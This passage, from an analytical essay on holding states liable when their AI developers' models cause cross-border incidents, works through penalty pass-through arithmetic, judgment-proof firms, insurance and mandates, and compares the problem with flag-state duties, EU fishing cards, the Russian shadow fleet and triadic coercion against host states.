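The United States came under similar pressure in 1784, after a Frenchman assaulted the secretary of the French legation in Philadelphia. Foreign governments protested at Pennsylvania's weak response, and Congress had no power to act. The first Congress under the Constitution later passed the Alien Tort Statute, which gave federal courts jurisdiction over civil wrongs that violate the law of nations. Foreign complaints about private conduct produced a lasting domestic remedy, although a court can recognise assault much more easily than carelessness in training an AI model.

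The comparison with employers also fails because a company tries to keep its costs down, whereas a government does what Posner and Sykes call "politically cost-effective". They still expect penalties to have some effect, because penalties take money from projects that officials would rather fund, anger domestic interest groups and damage a government's credibility in other negotiations. But they found no empirical studies to support the idea that bureaucracies respond to liability roughly as firms do, and they call it an optimistic conjecture. Voters may also care much more about other things than about penalties. In an authoritarian state, a leader who wants the dangerous conduct may answer to nobody whom a penalty could influence.

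### How much of the penalty reaches the developer

Pass-through puts a number on the transfer from state to company. For any one crossing, let S be the cost of the foreign penalty to the home state and q the chance that the penalty follows. Let F be the domestic penalty on the developer and d the chance that the home state imposes it. Then:

**pass-through = (d × F) / (q × S)**

F should include only what the foreign threat adds. A fine that the developer would have faced anyway may make it careful, but the threat didn't cause that care.

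Suppose, for illustration, that the foreign penalty would cost the home state $50bn and has an even chance of following a crossing, so the state expects to lose $25bn per crossing. The government can respond by fining the developer $1bn or by revoking a licence worth $50bn to the developer, and in either case there is a 40% chance that it will. The developer can take extra care that costs $150m a year and cuts the yearly risk of a crossing from 2% to 1%.

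| | $1bn fine | Loss of a $50bn licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's expected loss per crossing | $0.4bn | $20bn |
| Pass-through | 1.6% | 80% |
| Yearly saving to the developer from extra care | $4m | $200m |
| Yearly cost of the care | $150m | $150m |

The state saves $250m a year if the developer takes the extra care, which is one percentage point of $25bn. A developer facing only the fine would spend $150m to save $4m, so it won't take the extra care. If it faced losing its licence instead, the care would leave it $50m better off. The developer breaks even when it expects to lose $15bn per crossing, a pass-through of 60%.

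A harsher foreign threat changes the developer's incentives only if it leads the home government to raise its fine or impose it more reliably. If the threatening state doubled its penalty to $100bn and the domestic fine stayed at $1bn, the developer would still save only $4m by being careful, and pass-through would fall to 0.8%.

The threat to revoke the licence works in this example because the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the government would do it. If that chance were 25%, the care would save the developer $125m a year, which is less than it costs. The chance has to be at least 30% for the care to be worth its cost, and a government might well be less likely than that to close one of its leading AI companies.

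The example leaves out some things that would change the developer's decision. The developer may lose customers after a crossing whatever the government does, which makes care more attractive. But if care delays a new model and a competitor releases one first, that care costs more than the $150m. And nobody can currently measure whether a set of precautions lowers the risk of a crossing from 2% to 1%, so the managers and their government would both be guessing.

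Posner and Sykes would set the foreign penalty so that the state pays, on average, for the full harm done to others. If victims can trace only half of all harmful acts, a penalty of twice the harm achieves this. A $50bn penalty with an even chance of being imposed would suit a crossing that did $25bn of damage. Anything higher, they argue, leads to wasteful monitoring and discourages activities that are worth their risks. A threatening state may not mind discouraging its rival's AI industry, but it cannot lawfully scale up a penalty in this way as a countermeasure.

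### What a developer has to lose

A company can't lose more than it has, even though the formula puts no limit on F. Lawyers call someone who can't pay a claim in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100m in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

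Suppose the developer in the example is worth $10bn. Even if a crossing were certain to bankrupt it, extra care would save it only 1% of $10bn, or $100m a year, which is less than the $150m cost. No fine could therefore make the care worthwhile, however strongly the foreign state reacted.

This limit is tighter for an independent start-up than for an AI unit inside a very large company, if the parent company is also liable. A start-up's market value can also overstate how large a fine it could pay, because much of that value may be investors' hope of future profits, which a government can't collect. Revoking a licence can destroy those expected profits, which is one reason it can be a much stronger threat than a fine.

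Shavell found that the problem is milder if an injurer pays only when it has been negligent. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident, including those that happen despite its care. If a crossing is certain to ruin the $10bn developer, it expects to lose $200m a year if it is careless and $100m if it is careful, so care saves it less than the $150m that care costs. If the government penalised only carelessness, care would save the full $200m and be worth the $150m. A penalty that is too small under strict liability can therefore be large enough under a negligence rule, if the government can reliably tell who was careful.

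That result depends on Shavell's model treating care as effort, which does not reduce the firm's assets. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. Victims cannot claim money already spent on precautions, so a firm that expects to go bankrupt is partly spending money that would otherwise go to them. Staff and computing power for safety tests do cost money. Shavell considered the effect unimportant, though, and it probably is for a $10bn company deciding whether to spend $150m.

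Governments can also get round the limit by requiring liability insurance, so that the developer pays for the risk every year through its premiums. A fair premium for a $25bn liability would be $500m a year at a 2% risk and $250m at 1%, and the $250m saving would easily justify the extra care. The insurance would have to be compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, explains that a firm has no interest in insuring against losses it would never have to pay. The paper also cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

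But an insurer can charge careful firms a lower premium only if it can observe their care. Shavell warned that an insured nuclear operator might cut back on staff training if that made no difference to the premium, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reached a similar conclusion about what insurers can observe. An insurer can confirm that a data centre has a locked door and a shutdown procedure. It would have much more trouble judging whether a new model will follow its developer's instructions outside the tests. If it charged every developer the same premium, compulsory insurance could make them less careful than before.

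A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would also exclude careful small developers. It could make investors or parent companies liable, which helps if they have money at stake and some influence over the developer. Or it could threaten managers with prison. Posner and Sykes note that a state, unlike an employer, can imprison employees, so it has a penalty left when fines have reached their limit. It would still have to prove that a particular manager had committed a crime, which is hard after an accident that even the engineers may not be able to explain.

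### Ordering the care instead

A government that can't make carelessness expensive enough can require precautions in advance. In the fine-only case, the developer won't spend $150m on precautions to save $4m, but the state would gain $250m from them. If the government counts the developer's $150m as a cost to the country, a rule requiring the precautions leaves $100m a year to cover inspectors, legal disputes and political resistance. If those costs exceed $100m, the foreign threat alone doesn't justify the rule, although the government may want it for domestic reasons.

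The government's decision depends heavily on whose costs it counts. An administration that ignored the developer's expenses could accept up to $250m in other costs. One that saw its AI companies as essential to national power might count a month's delay in their work as a much larger loss than the company's own $150m. The government could also pay for the precautions itself and still save $100m a year before administrative costs, but it would then need to check that the company spent the money on them.

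A weak foreign threat can remove the case for the rule. If the home state thought that fewer than three in ten crossings would lead to the $50bn penalty, the precautions would save it less than $150m a year, and even a government with free, perfect inspectors would not regulate the developer. Poor enforcement can have the same effect. If the developer complied with the letter of the rule but achieved only half the reduction in risk, the state would save $125m.

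The great advantage of mandates over penalties is that they can work on a company with few assets. The developer has to take the required precautions before it can operate, even if it could not pay a large penalty afterwards. But Shavell points out that the authority has to be able to devise suitable rules, and that a company that meets them still has no reason to consider the remaining risk when it decides how much to expand. A developer could carry out every required test and then start ten training runs, when it would have started only five if it had considered that risk. Shavell thought a combination of the two policies was probably best because each has weaknesses.

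### When the government can't see the effort

Suppose a government can see accidents but not how hard a company tried to avoid them. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) analyses a similar problem, in which a ruler relies on a local agent to prevent disturbances such as riots or raids. The agent's effort makes large disturbances less likely but can't rule them out, so after one happens the ruler can't tell whether the agent was lazy or unlucky. The ruler can step in with force, which hurts both of them, or leave the agent in charge.

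The main result is that even under the best available policy, the ruler has to punish from time to time, and the punishment may fall on an agent who was doing what the ruler wanted. If the ruler always forgave large disturbances, the agent would have no reason to make an effort. If the ruler could bind himself in advance, he would threaten to intervene permanently, because such a severe threat would let him intervene less often. Without that ability, he has to make his interventions temporary, and the harsher they are, the sooner cooperation has to resume, since otherwise he would not carry them out.

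Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate this with Rome's German frontier. In AD 9 Arminius, a tribal noble with Roman citizenship, led an uprising that destroyed three legions. The Romans fought a brutal punitive campaign in AD 14–16. The emperor Tiberius then recalled the army and went back to dealing with the tribes through their leaders. More raids and punitive expeditions followed in AD 21, 42 and 50. The sequence resembles the model's cycle, but it doesn't show how hard the tribal leaders tried to prevent the raids, or whether the campaigns made them try harder.

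The theory could apply to AI twice, first to the threatening state's control of the home state and then to the home state's control of the developer. It assumes that the agent is better than the principal at preventing trouble, which is true of developers because they know their own models best. It also assumes that the principal can take over the task and do better than an agent that makes no effort. A home government could perhaps do that by suspending a developer's operations. A foreign government can't run the developer's safety tests, and sabotaging the developer's data centre is about the closest it could come to taking over.

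The model also assumes that the very largest disturbances almost always mean the agent was idle, so the ruler can reserve punishment for those and seldom hurt a diligent agent. This assumption seems less plausible for the worst AI accidents. If nobody knows how to keep the most capable systems reliably under control, a careful developer with a very capable model could cause a larger disaster than a careless developer with a weak one. Punishment also makes sense only if the relationship continues, and a big enough catastrophe might end it.

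The model also helps explain when a government would use something other than fines. Padró i Miquel and Yared show that if the agent could pay any amount, the ruler would always prefer larger payments to force, because he gains from payments and loses from fighting. Force is useful only because the agent's ability to pay is limited, much as in Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms. The ruler will replace the agent instead of intervening if replacement is easy enough.

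A government with several competing developers can do something similar by revoking one company's licence and letting the others serve its customers. It would lose less by doing so than a government with a single national champion, so its threat should be easier to believe. The threatening state cannot replace the home government in this way.

A developer has less incentive to take care if the government would only ever suspend its licence temporarily. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a suspension would cost the developer $5bn and the chance of one was again 40%. Extra care would then save the developer $20m a year, less than the $150m it costs.

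### Punishing every crossing or only poor supervision

A threatening state has to decide whether to penalise the home state for every crossing (a strict rule) or only for failing to supervise its developers (a fault-based rule). The legal duty of due diligence is fault-based. Posner and Sykes describe a similar rule for sexual harassment at work, under which an employer pays only if it failed to set up and enforce a policy against harassment.

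With the illustrative numbers, a home state that leaves its developer alone expects to lose $500m a year under either rule. Effective supervision reduces the expected loss to $250m under a strict rule, because crossings still happen, and to zero under a fault-based rule if the threatening state judges supervision accurately. Supervision therefore saves the government twice as much under the fault-based rule. Subtracting the developer's $150m leaves $350m a year to spend on inspectors and overcoming resistance, compared with $100m under the strict rule.

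Mistakes reduce this advantage. Suppose the threatening state is as likely to excuse a careless government as to blame a careful one. If it makes each mistake a third of the time, a careless home state expects to lose about $333m a year and a careful one about $83m. The difference is $250m, the same as under the strict rule. So with these numbers, a fault-based rule gives the home state the stronger incentive only if the threatening state errs less than a third of the time. Foreign officials might not be that accurate when judging from another country's secret inspection reports, if they could see them at all.

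The strict rule requires less information than a fault-based one. The threatening state has to know that a crossing occurred and whose system it was, which is already hard, but it doesn't have to know what the home government had done or what a reasonable government would have done. The home state also benefits under the strict rule from precautions that outsiders can't see, such as privately persuading a company to delay a dangerous experiment. Under a fault-based rule, the home state does best by doing whatever foreign examiners look for. It might pass an impressive licensing law and hire many inspectors without learning much about the models.

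A fault-based rule also gives a government no reason to limit the number of risky projects once it has met the standard of supervision. Suppose a country has a dozen developers, each careful enough that its yearly risk of a crossing is only 1%. If the risks are independent, at least one crossing will occur in about one year in nine. Under a strict rule, the home state expects to lose $3bn a year and would lose less if it had fewer developers, whereas under an accurate fault-based rule it loses nothing, however many it has. Posner and Sykes doubt, however, that governments adjust the scale of their activities to such costs the way businesses do.

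The home state in that example has done everything the threatening state could reasonably ask, yet under a strict rule it still faces a $50bn penalty about once every eighteen years. Its leaders would find that hard to explain at home, and they might decide that supervision wasn't worth the trouble. That would be a mistake on these numbers, since a dozen careless developers would cost the state twice as much, but a government that has just been punished despite its efforts is unlikely to decide by comparing expected costs. Under a fault-based rule, a careful government has less reason to conceal a crossing, provided that it trusts the threatening state to judge it fairly.

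But a fault-based rule may also tempt a home state to inspect its AI developers less closely. According to Posner and Sykes, employers may similarly monitor less because their records can become evidence against them in court. A threatening state could counter this by presuming poor supervision after every crossing unless the home state's inspection records show otherwise. The home state would then gain by keeping good records, but it would have to show a rival how its best AI systems work and where their defences are weak.

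## Has pressure on flag states changed how shipowners behave?

Governments have long pressed one another over the conduct of private shipping companies. A merchant ship gets its nationality by registering with a state and flies that state's flag. On the high seas, this flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, with few exceptions. A coastal country troubled by foreign trawlers or leaky tankers can seldom board them far from shore, so it has to get the flag state to act. Similarly, if a foreign AI model enters a country's networks, that country has to work through the developer's home state.

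### What a flag state owes other states

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships. Article 94 requires the state to control those ships effectively in "administrative, technical and social matters". It must keep a register, have qualified surveyors check the ships periodically, and make sure that officers and crew are competent. Article 217, which covers pollution, requires the flag state to stop a ship from sailing until it meets international standards, and to set penalties severe enough to discourage violations wherever they occur.

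If a state has clear grounds to think that a ship is badly controlled, it can report the ship to the flag state, which must investigate and, where appropriate, fix the problem. No treaty gives governments a comparable right to complain about a foreign AI developer.

The Convention doesn't say directly what a flag state owes when its ships fish illegally in another country's waters. In March 2013 a commission of seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a flag state must do about illegal fishing by its vessels in another state's exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The commission also asked how far the flag state is liable for such fishing. ITLOS answered in *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission (SRFC)* (2015).

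The Tribunal held that the coastal state has primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing in its zone, but that the flag state has a "responsibility to ensure" that its vessels don't fish there illegally. The judges took this phrase from a 2011 opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. The judges in that case wanted a middle course, because they thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, but unsatisfactory to let the state off merely because the company's conduct isn't attributable to it. A flag state therefore has to do its utmost to prevent illegal fishing by its vessels, but it doesn't have to succeed.

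The general duty of due diligence includes some specific requirements. A flag state must investigate a coastal state's complaint and report back on what it did. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as scientific knowledge improves. Penalties must also be high enough to deter illegal fishing and remove the profit from it. This penalty requirement sets a legal minimum for F, the domestic penalty in the pass-through formula, whether or not a foreign state has made a threat. A red-lines treaty could copy the requirement, which would probably do more than a general promise to supervise developers.

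A flag state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for its vessels' offences, because only its own failure to act can put it in breach. ITLOS added that the number of offences is irrelevant to whether the state has breached its duty. A state that supervises its fleet properly is not in breach even if a hundred of its trawlers poach, although in practice that many offences would be good evidence of poor supervision. One poaching trawler may be enough for a breach if nobody was supervising it. As under any fault-based rule, a government with adequate supervision has no legal reason to limit the size of its fleet.

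The opinion isn't binding, and the Tribunal confined it to the waters of the seven states. But Owen (2016) explains in *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion in Case No. 21* that other coastal states could also use the Tribunal's reasoning, because it rests on the Convention and on general rules of state responsibility. If both states have joined the Convention, a coastal state can usually take a flag state to binding arbitration without asking for its consent again. The coastal state would then have to prove the breach, and Owen notes that the Tribunal worded the required measures broadly enough to leave room for argument.

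### Why a country sells its flag

Shipowners, unlike most companies, can choose which government supervises them without moving their business. Countries such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. The country earns fees, and the owner gets lower taxes, lighter rules and quick paperwork. According to *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025), open registries hold more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet.

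After the Second World War, trade unions objected that such countries could not control ships whose owners lived elsewhere. Article 91 seems to deal with this by requiring a "genuine link" between ship and state, but governments never agreed on what the link was. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought a case against Guinea on behalf of a tanker, the *Saiga*. In 1999 Guinea used the requirement to argue that it didn't have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner. The Tribunal disagreed, holding that the link exists to help flag states carry out their duties and that a state that suspects poor control should report it to the flag state.

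Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the unions' worry is now mostly out of date. A small country can run a responsible registry with a few offices in shipping hubs, the power to strike off bad ships, and help from classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships against technical rules. Liberia and the Marshall Islands both have good reputations. The current problem is registries that could control their ships but don't want to, which the trade journal Lloyd's List calls "flags of deceit". The same distinction between capacity and will applies to the home states of AI developers. The shipping record gives some reason for optimism about capacity, but Liberia can hire from an old and large profession of ship inspectors, while few people can yet test a frontier AI model.

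Open registries also limit what a strict flag state can achieve. Suppose it orders repairs that would cost an owner $3m, and another registry would take the ship as it is for $100,000 in fees and lost time. The owner saves $2.9m by leaving. Raising the fine for skipping the repairs from $5m to $50m makes no difference, because an owner who has already left won't pay it. The cost of leaving caps the burden a flag state can impose, much as a company's assets cap what a court can take from it. Foreign pressure on one registry therefore does little unless lax registries also become more expensive to use, which two systems try to bring about.

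### The EU's fishing cards

The European Union is one of the world's largest fish importers, and since 2010 it has used access to its market to put pressure on flag states. The flag state must certify that imported fish were caught legally. If the European Commission finds that a country isn't controlling its fleet, it issues a formal warning, called a yellow card, that lists the failings and suggests remedies. If the country doesn't improve, it gets a red card, and the EU bans fish caught by any vessel under its flag, even if the vessel's owner has been careful. The EU lifts the card once the country has fixed the problems.

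Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015, when it was selling the EU more than €500m of seafood a year. Its main fisheries law dated from 1947. In November 2015 the military government replaced it by decree, bringing in satellite tracking for larger commercial vessels, inspections as boats left and re-entered port, and far higher fines. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019 without ever banning Thai fish.

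That is close to the ideal result for a deterrent threat, because the law changed without the EU having to impose the penalty. But Thailand was also under other pressure. Reports of forced labour on Thai boats had alarmed Western supermarkets, and in 2014 the United States had moved Thailand to the bottom tier of its annual ranking on human trafficking. The Thai government also ruled by decree at the time, so it could override the fishing industry more easily than a parliament could. In December 2024, almost six years after the EU lifted the card, Thailand's elected lower house voted to relax several of the rules, following years of complaints from boat owners.

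Some owners changed flags instead of complying with Thailand's reforms. By 2017 seven Thai-owned trawlers had switched from the Thai flag to Djibouti's and were fishing off Somalia. Nobody has a good count of illegal catches before or after the reforms, so the changes in Thai law are much better documented than any change in how boats fish.

Sri Lanka received a yellow card in November 2012, and in October 2014 the Commission concluded that the country still lacked adequate tracking and penalties for its high-seas fleet. The EU's import ban began in January 2015, the same month Sri Lankans elected a new president. The country's total seafood exports fell by about a third that year. The government fitted satellite trackers to its high-seas boats and raised fines, and the EU lifted the ban in June 2016. Exports had largely recovered by the end of 2017. However, British patrols around the Chagos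 Islands kept catching Sri Lankan boats, so the reforms evidently didn't stop every skipper from fishing illegally.

The European Commission's cards work on governments partly because they threaten businesses that did nothing wrong. Thai canneries and exporters stood to lose the European market because of what other people's boats had done. They knew what to lobby for because the Commission had published a remedy, and they could expect the pressure to stop if Thailand complied.

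The EU's red cards, which ban imports of a country's fish, also only work on countries that sell fish to the EU. The Commission gave them to Comoros in 2017 and Cameroon in 2023, partly because of the foreign-owned vessels on their registers. Both later became important flags for tankers carrying sanctioned oil, and a fish ban puts little pressure on a registry that earns its fees from tankers.

### Inspections in port

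Under port state control, a country may inspect a foreign ship that calls at its ports and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects, without relying on the flag state. European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which ranks flags as white, grey or black by how often inspectors have detained their ships over three years. In 2024 about 4% of its inspections ended in detention.

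A flag's rank affects each ship's risk rating. Inspectors check high-risk ships about every six months and the safest only every two or three years. A well-kept ship under a blacklisted flag may therefore lose time in port because of how other owners under that flag run their ships. Its owner has a reason to switch to a better flag, and registries that want such customers have an incentive to remove their worst ships. This mild collective punishment works through the registry's commercial interest, even if no official cares about a foreign threat.

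The economists Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied Swedish inspection records and reported in 2008 that after one inspection, ships had 63% fewer defects at the next. Some of this large improvement may come from owners learning what inspectors look for, and fewer defects don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. In later work, Cariou and Wolff found that ships in poor condition were also more likely to change flag, so inspections seem to have improved some ships but only led owners to register others under a different flag.

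For AI, the equivalent would be a government testing every foreign model before companies could sell it in that country. This would give the government direct leverage over the developer, even if the developer's home state didn't cooperate. But port inspectors can only inspect ships that enter the port. Market testing would likewise miss a model that breaks into a foreign network during a test in its developer's own data centre, because that model hasn't entered any market.

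### Tankers that carry sanctioned oil

The "shadow fleet" is the hardest test of pressure on flag states. These old tankers with obscure owners carry oil for Russia, Iran and Venezuela in defiance of Western sanctions. In December 2022 the G7 countries barred their own companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold above a set price. Russia built a fleet that could operate without those companies, reportedly for $14bn, according to *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. Britain, the EU and the United States then sanctioned hundreds of individual tankers and lobbied the flag registries to remove them.

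Many registries have changed their behavior. Raghunandan and Wickenden of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) found in *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) that Panama had tightened its conditions and added only 24 shadow vessels in 2025, 63% fewer than the year before. Barbados had never flagged a shadow tanker before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but went on to register 92. By autumn 2026, Barbados and Palau had removed every sanctioned shadow tanker from their registers, and Panama had cut its number by almost two-thirds since May 2025, according to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026).

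The pressure did change how flag states themselves behave, and at fairly low cost. RUSI ranks diplomatic outreach and technical help to registries among the most effective measures taken against the shadow fleet. They worked partly because some governments had never chosen to help Russia. Many small countries had hired private companies to run their registries and didn't know that these had signed up sanctioned tankers, according to *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers*, an analysis by the maritime data firm Windward. The companies were acting as the governments' agents without supervision. In one case the EU and Britain sanctioned the company itself, Intershipping Services, which operates the Comoros registry. CREA reports that registrations of shadow tankers in Comoros and Gambia collapsed within months.

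Shipowners responded mostly by changing flags. Raghunandan and Wickenden counted 134 vessels that changed flag within three months of being sanctioned, and 85 that changed at least twice within six months. Six registries that had never flagged a ship carrying Russian oil before the invasion had 162 shadow vessels between them by September 2025. Oman had 33, all of which had changed owner that year, and 30 of them changed owner and flag in the same month. Most of these had been in the fleet of a subsidiary of a Russian state shipping company and now belonged, on paper, to three firms in the United Arab Emirates.

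On 26 May 2026, Cameroon's authorities struck 38 sanctioned tankers off the country's ship register. Windward later found that five had switched to the flag of Sierra Leone, four to Equatorial Guinea's, two to Russia's and one to Myanmar's, while two had no known flag. The other 24 were still broadcasting that they were Cameroonian.

Equatorial Guinea's register was then growing quickly, and Windward could not establish who was running it. A Turkish company claimed on its website to run the register but told Windward that its contract had been suspended. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), a monthly count from Kyiv, lists 41 tankers that carried Russian oil under the country's flag between December 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Of these, 20 had come from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already moved to other registers, mainly Russia's. Sierra Leone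 was one of the seven states that, as victims of illegal fishing, had asked the Tribunal what flag states owe to others. In October 2026, ships flying its own flag carried 19% of the shadow fleet's shipments.

### False flags and the Russian flag

As legitimate registries closed, more owners sailed under false flags, claiming registrations that had expired or never existed, sometimes with papers from a fraudulent website. Raghunandan and Wickenden found 15 shadow vessels doing this in December 2024 and 90 in September 2025. This was more dangerous for coastal countries than lax registration, because a false flag voids a ship's insurance, which may leave taxpayers to pay for an oil spill.

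But using false flags was also a mistake by the owners. A ship under a false flag is legally stateless, and Article 110 of the Convention allows warships to board a vessel on the high seas if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless. American forces began intercepting stateless tankers near Venezuela in late 2025, and European navies followed. Windward counts 13 tankers boarded and detained in European and British coastal waters in the first half of 2026. CREA credits the detentions with reducing the number of shadow vessels under false flags from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June. Here owners did change their behaviour, in response to pressure on their ships rather than on flag states.

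False flagging has kept spreading elsewhere. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, lists 587 ships of all kinds under false flags, up from 529 in April. The agency adopted guidelines in April that call for stricter checks before registration, but it depends on member states to apply them. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality.

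Owners who wanted protection from boarding increasingly registered their ships in Russia. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian register. CREA found that 87% of them were already under sanctions and that 56% had flown at least one false flag before joining. Forty-one of the sanctioned vessels that Comoros had flagged at its peak now flew the Russian flag.

New Russian registrations fell from 25 in December 2025 to three in June 2026. Another 86 shadow-fleet ships then moved to the Russian flag between the start of July and early October, the fastest rate so far, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026), which draws on Lloyd's List data. By October, Russian-flagged tankers accounted for 44% of the shadow fleet's shipments in KSE Institute's count. RUSI had argued that Moscow was unlikely to take in most of the fleet,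 because it would then be openly responsible for a lot of decrepit ships, but that forecast has not held up well.

On 3 December President Vladimir Putin signed an order to speed up the transfers. According to The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*, the order covers large ships up to 25 years old that Russian interests own or charter, and it waives some of the usual permits, including the licence to carry dangerous goods. Foreign pressure has therefore left these ships under a flag state that applies looser rules than its own law normally requires.

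Boarding a Russian-flagged tanker is much more serious than boarding a stateless one. While American forces were pursuing the tanker *Bella 1*, it registered in Russia under a new name, and Russia sent military forces to protect it. The Americans boarded it anyway, and the American and British governments maintain that the registration could not take effect during a pursuit. Few governments would want to face such confrontations regularly in the English Channel.

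*Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, offers a more hopeful reading. The shadow fleet let Russia operate hundreds of tankers while denying any connection with them. Russia loses that deniability with each ship that takes its flag, because it then legally owes other countries all the duties of a flag state. In March 2026, however, the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month. CREA reports that Russia mounted no salvage operation and left the problem to Libya, Malta and Italy. Clear legal responsibility therefore helps only if someone can make the responsible state act on it.

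### Did the oil stop moving?

The shadow fleet carried about 3.6 million barrels a day of Russian crude and oil products in October 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, although Russia's total seaborne exports fell by 6%. KSE Institute found that 93% of the shadow tankers in use were more than 15 years old. There is no sign in these figures that owners became more careful.

The volume of crude the fleet carried isn't a clean test of pressure on registries, because other things affected it too. Lin (2026) explains in *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* that Ukrainian drones had put more than a third of Russia's refining capacity out of action by June, which left more crude to export. Without pressure on registries, the fleet might have carried even more.

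Lin's figures also show that the clampdown changed who carried the oil. Chinese operators loaded 24.7 million barrels of Russian crude in January 2026 and 20.2 million in June, while loadings by operators based in the Emirates fell from 18.6 million to 11.6 million. Over the same months, Botswana, Madagascar and other flag states removed dozens of tankers with a history in the Russian trade from their registers. Russian companies then loaded more, and their 18.7 million barrels in June was their highest monthly total since October 2023. Greek companies also increased their share in the spring. So some private operators probably left the trade when flags became hard to get. State-backed operators stayed, and Russia exported more crude in June than in May.

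To further penalise shipowners who use bad flags, RUSI proposes that Britain and the EU publish an official list of high-risk registries, using criteria such as inspection results and the number of sanctioned ships. Banks and insurers could then refuse business with any vessel under those flags. This would extend the approach of port state control to tankers that avoid Western ports. It would have less effect on Russian-flagged ships, which already mostly do without Western banks and insurers.

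### What would be different with AI developers

A home state that licensed its AI developers would have much the same power over them as a flag state has over ships, including the power to revoke a developer's licence. The EU's card system is probably the best model for using foreign market access to make the home state exercise that power. A group of importing countries could tell a home state which parts of its supervision were inadequate, set a deadline, and bar all of its developers' services if nothing changed. Careful developers would then have a reason to lobby for supervision of the careless ones, as Thailand's exporters had.

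The EU can buy its tuna from someone else, but if it barred American AI services, European companies would lose tools they might not be able to replace with equally good ones. The US government would know this when deciding whether to believe the threat. A ban would also do little about models with downloadable weights, since users who already had copies could keep running them.

An AI developer can't change its home state as easily as a shipowner can change a tanker's flag. A shipowner can fill in forms while the ship keeps sailing, but a developer needs data centres, electricity and specialist staff, and would take years to set these up in another country. A home state could therefore impose much heavier burdens than Panama can without driving companies away. A developer might still put its riskiest training runs in a permissive country while keeping its headquarters at home.

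The largest difference is in the governments involved. Panama and Barbados earned only fees from the shadow tankers and did a lot of other business with the countries that were complaining. Russia needed the oil sold, so it gave the ships its flag and, at times, a naval escort. The United States and China value their AI developers for their own sake, so their position is much closer to Russia's than to Panama's. A threatened government might respond as Russia did, by relaxing the rules for the companies under attack and treating any move against them as a move against itself.

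On the other hand, closing registries one by one failed because shipowners could always move to another. Frontier AI developers are based in very few countries. If the United States and China both supervised their developers strictly, a company that wanted to escape supervision would have hardly anywhere to go.

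## Does punishing host states stop armed groups and hackers on their soil?

States often make much harsher threats over armed groups than over shipping. When militants attack a country from a neighbour's territory, the victim may bomb the neighbour's army or power stations to make its government act against the militants. The political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili call this triadic coercion, because it involves a coercing state, a host state and a group on the host's soil. Their definition, quoted in English's (2019) review of their book *Triadic Coercion*, covers hosts that shelter a group as well as hosts that actively help it. The host is in much the same position as an AI developer's home state, since it is punished for attacks it may not have ordered.

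### Strong hosts and weak hosts

In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), Pearlman and Atzili examined seventy years of Israeli threats and strikes against host states. They covered all of Israel's neighbours since 1949 (Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority), so they couldn't pick only the cases that suited them. Several of these countries went from weak governments to strong ones while Israel remained the coercing state, which allows comparisons within one country. The book also covers, more briefly, India's pressure on Pakistan and Turkey's on Iraq, Syria and Iran.

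Pearlman and Atzili found that triadic coercion works only if the host's regime is strong, even though a coercing state normally prefers a weak opponent. In an interview, *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, Triadic Coercion*, they explain that a strong regime has political cohesion and institutional capacity. Cohesion means its leaders can agree that avoiding foreign attacks matters more than one faction's ties to the armed group. Capacity means it can design measures against the group and carry them out even if they are unpopular. A host can be strong in this sense and still have a much weaker army than the state threatening it.

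Pearlman and Atzili say in their *Preface and Acknowledgments* that they judged a regime's strength by its origins, internal composition, institutions and connections to society. These measures are better than calling a regime strong because it suppressed the group, which would make this finding circular. Still, knowing how a case ended might influence how a researcher applies them.

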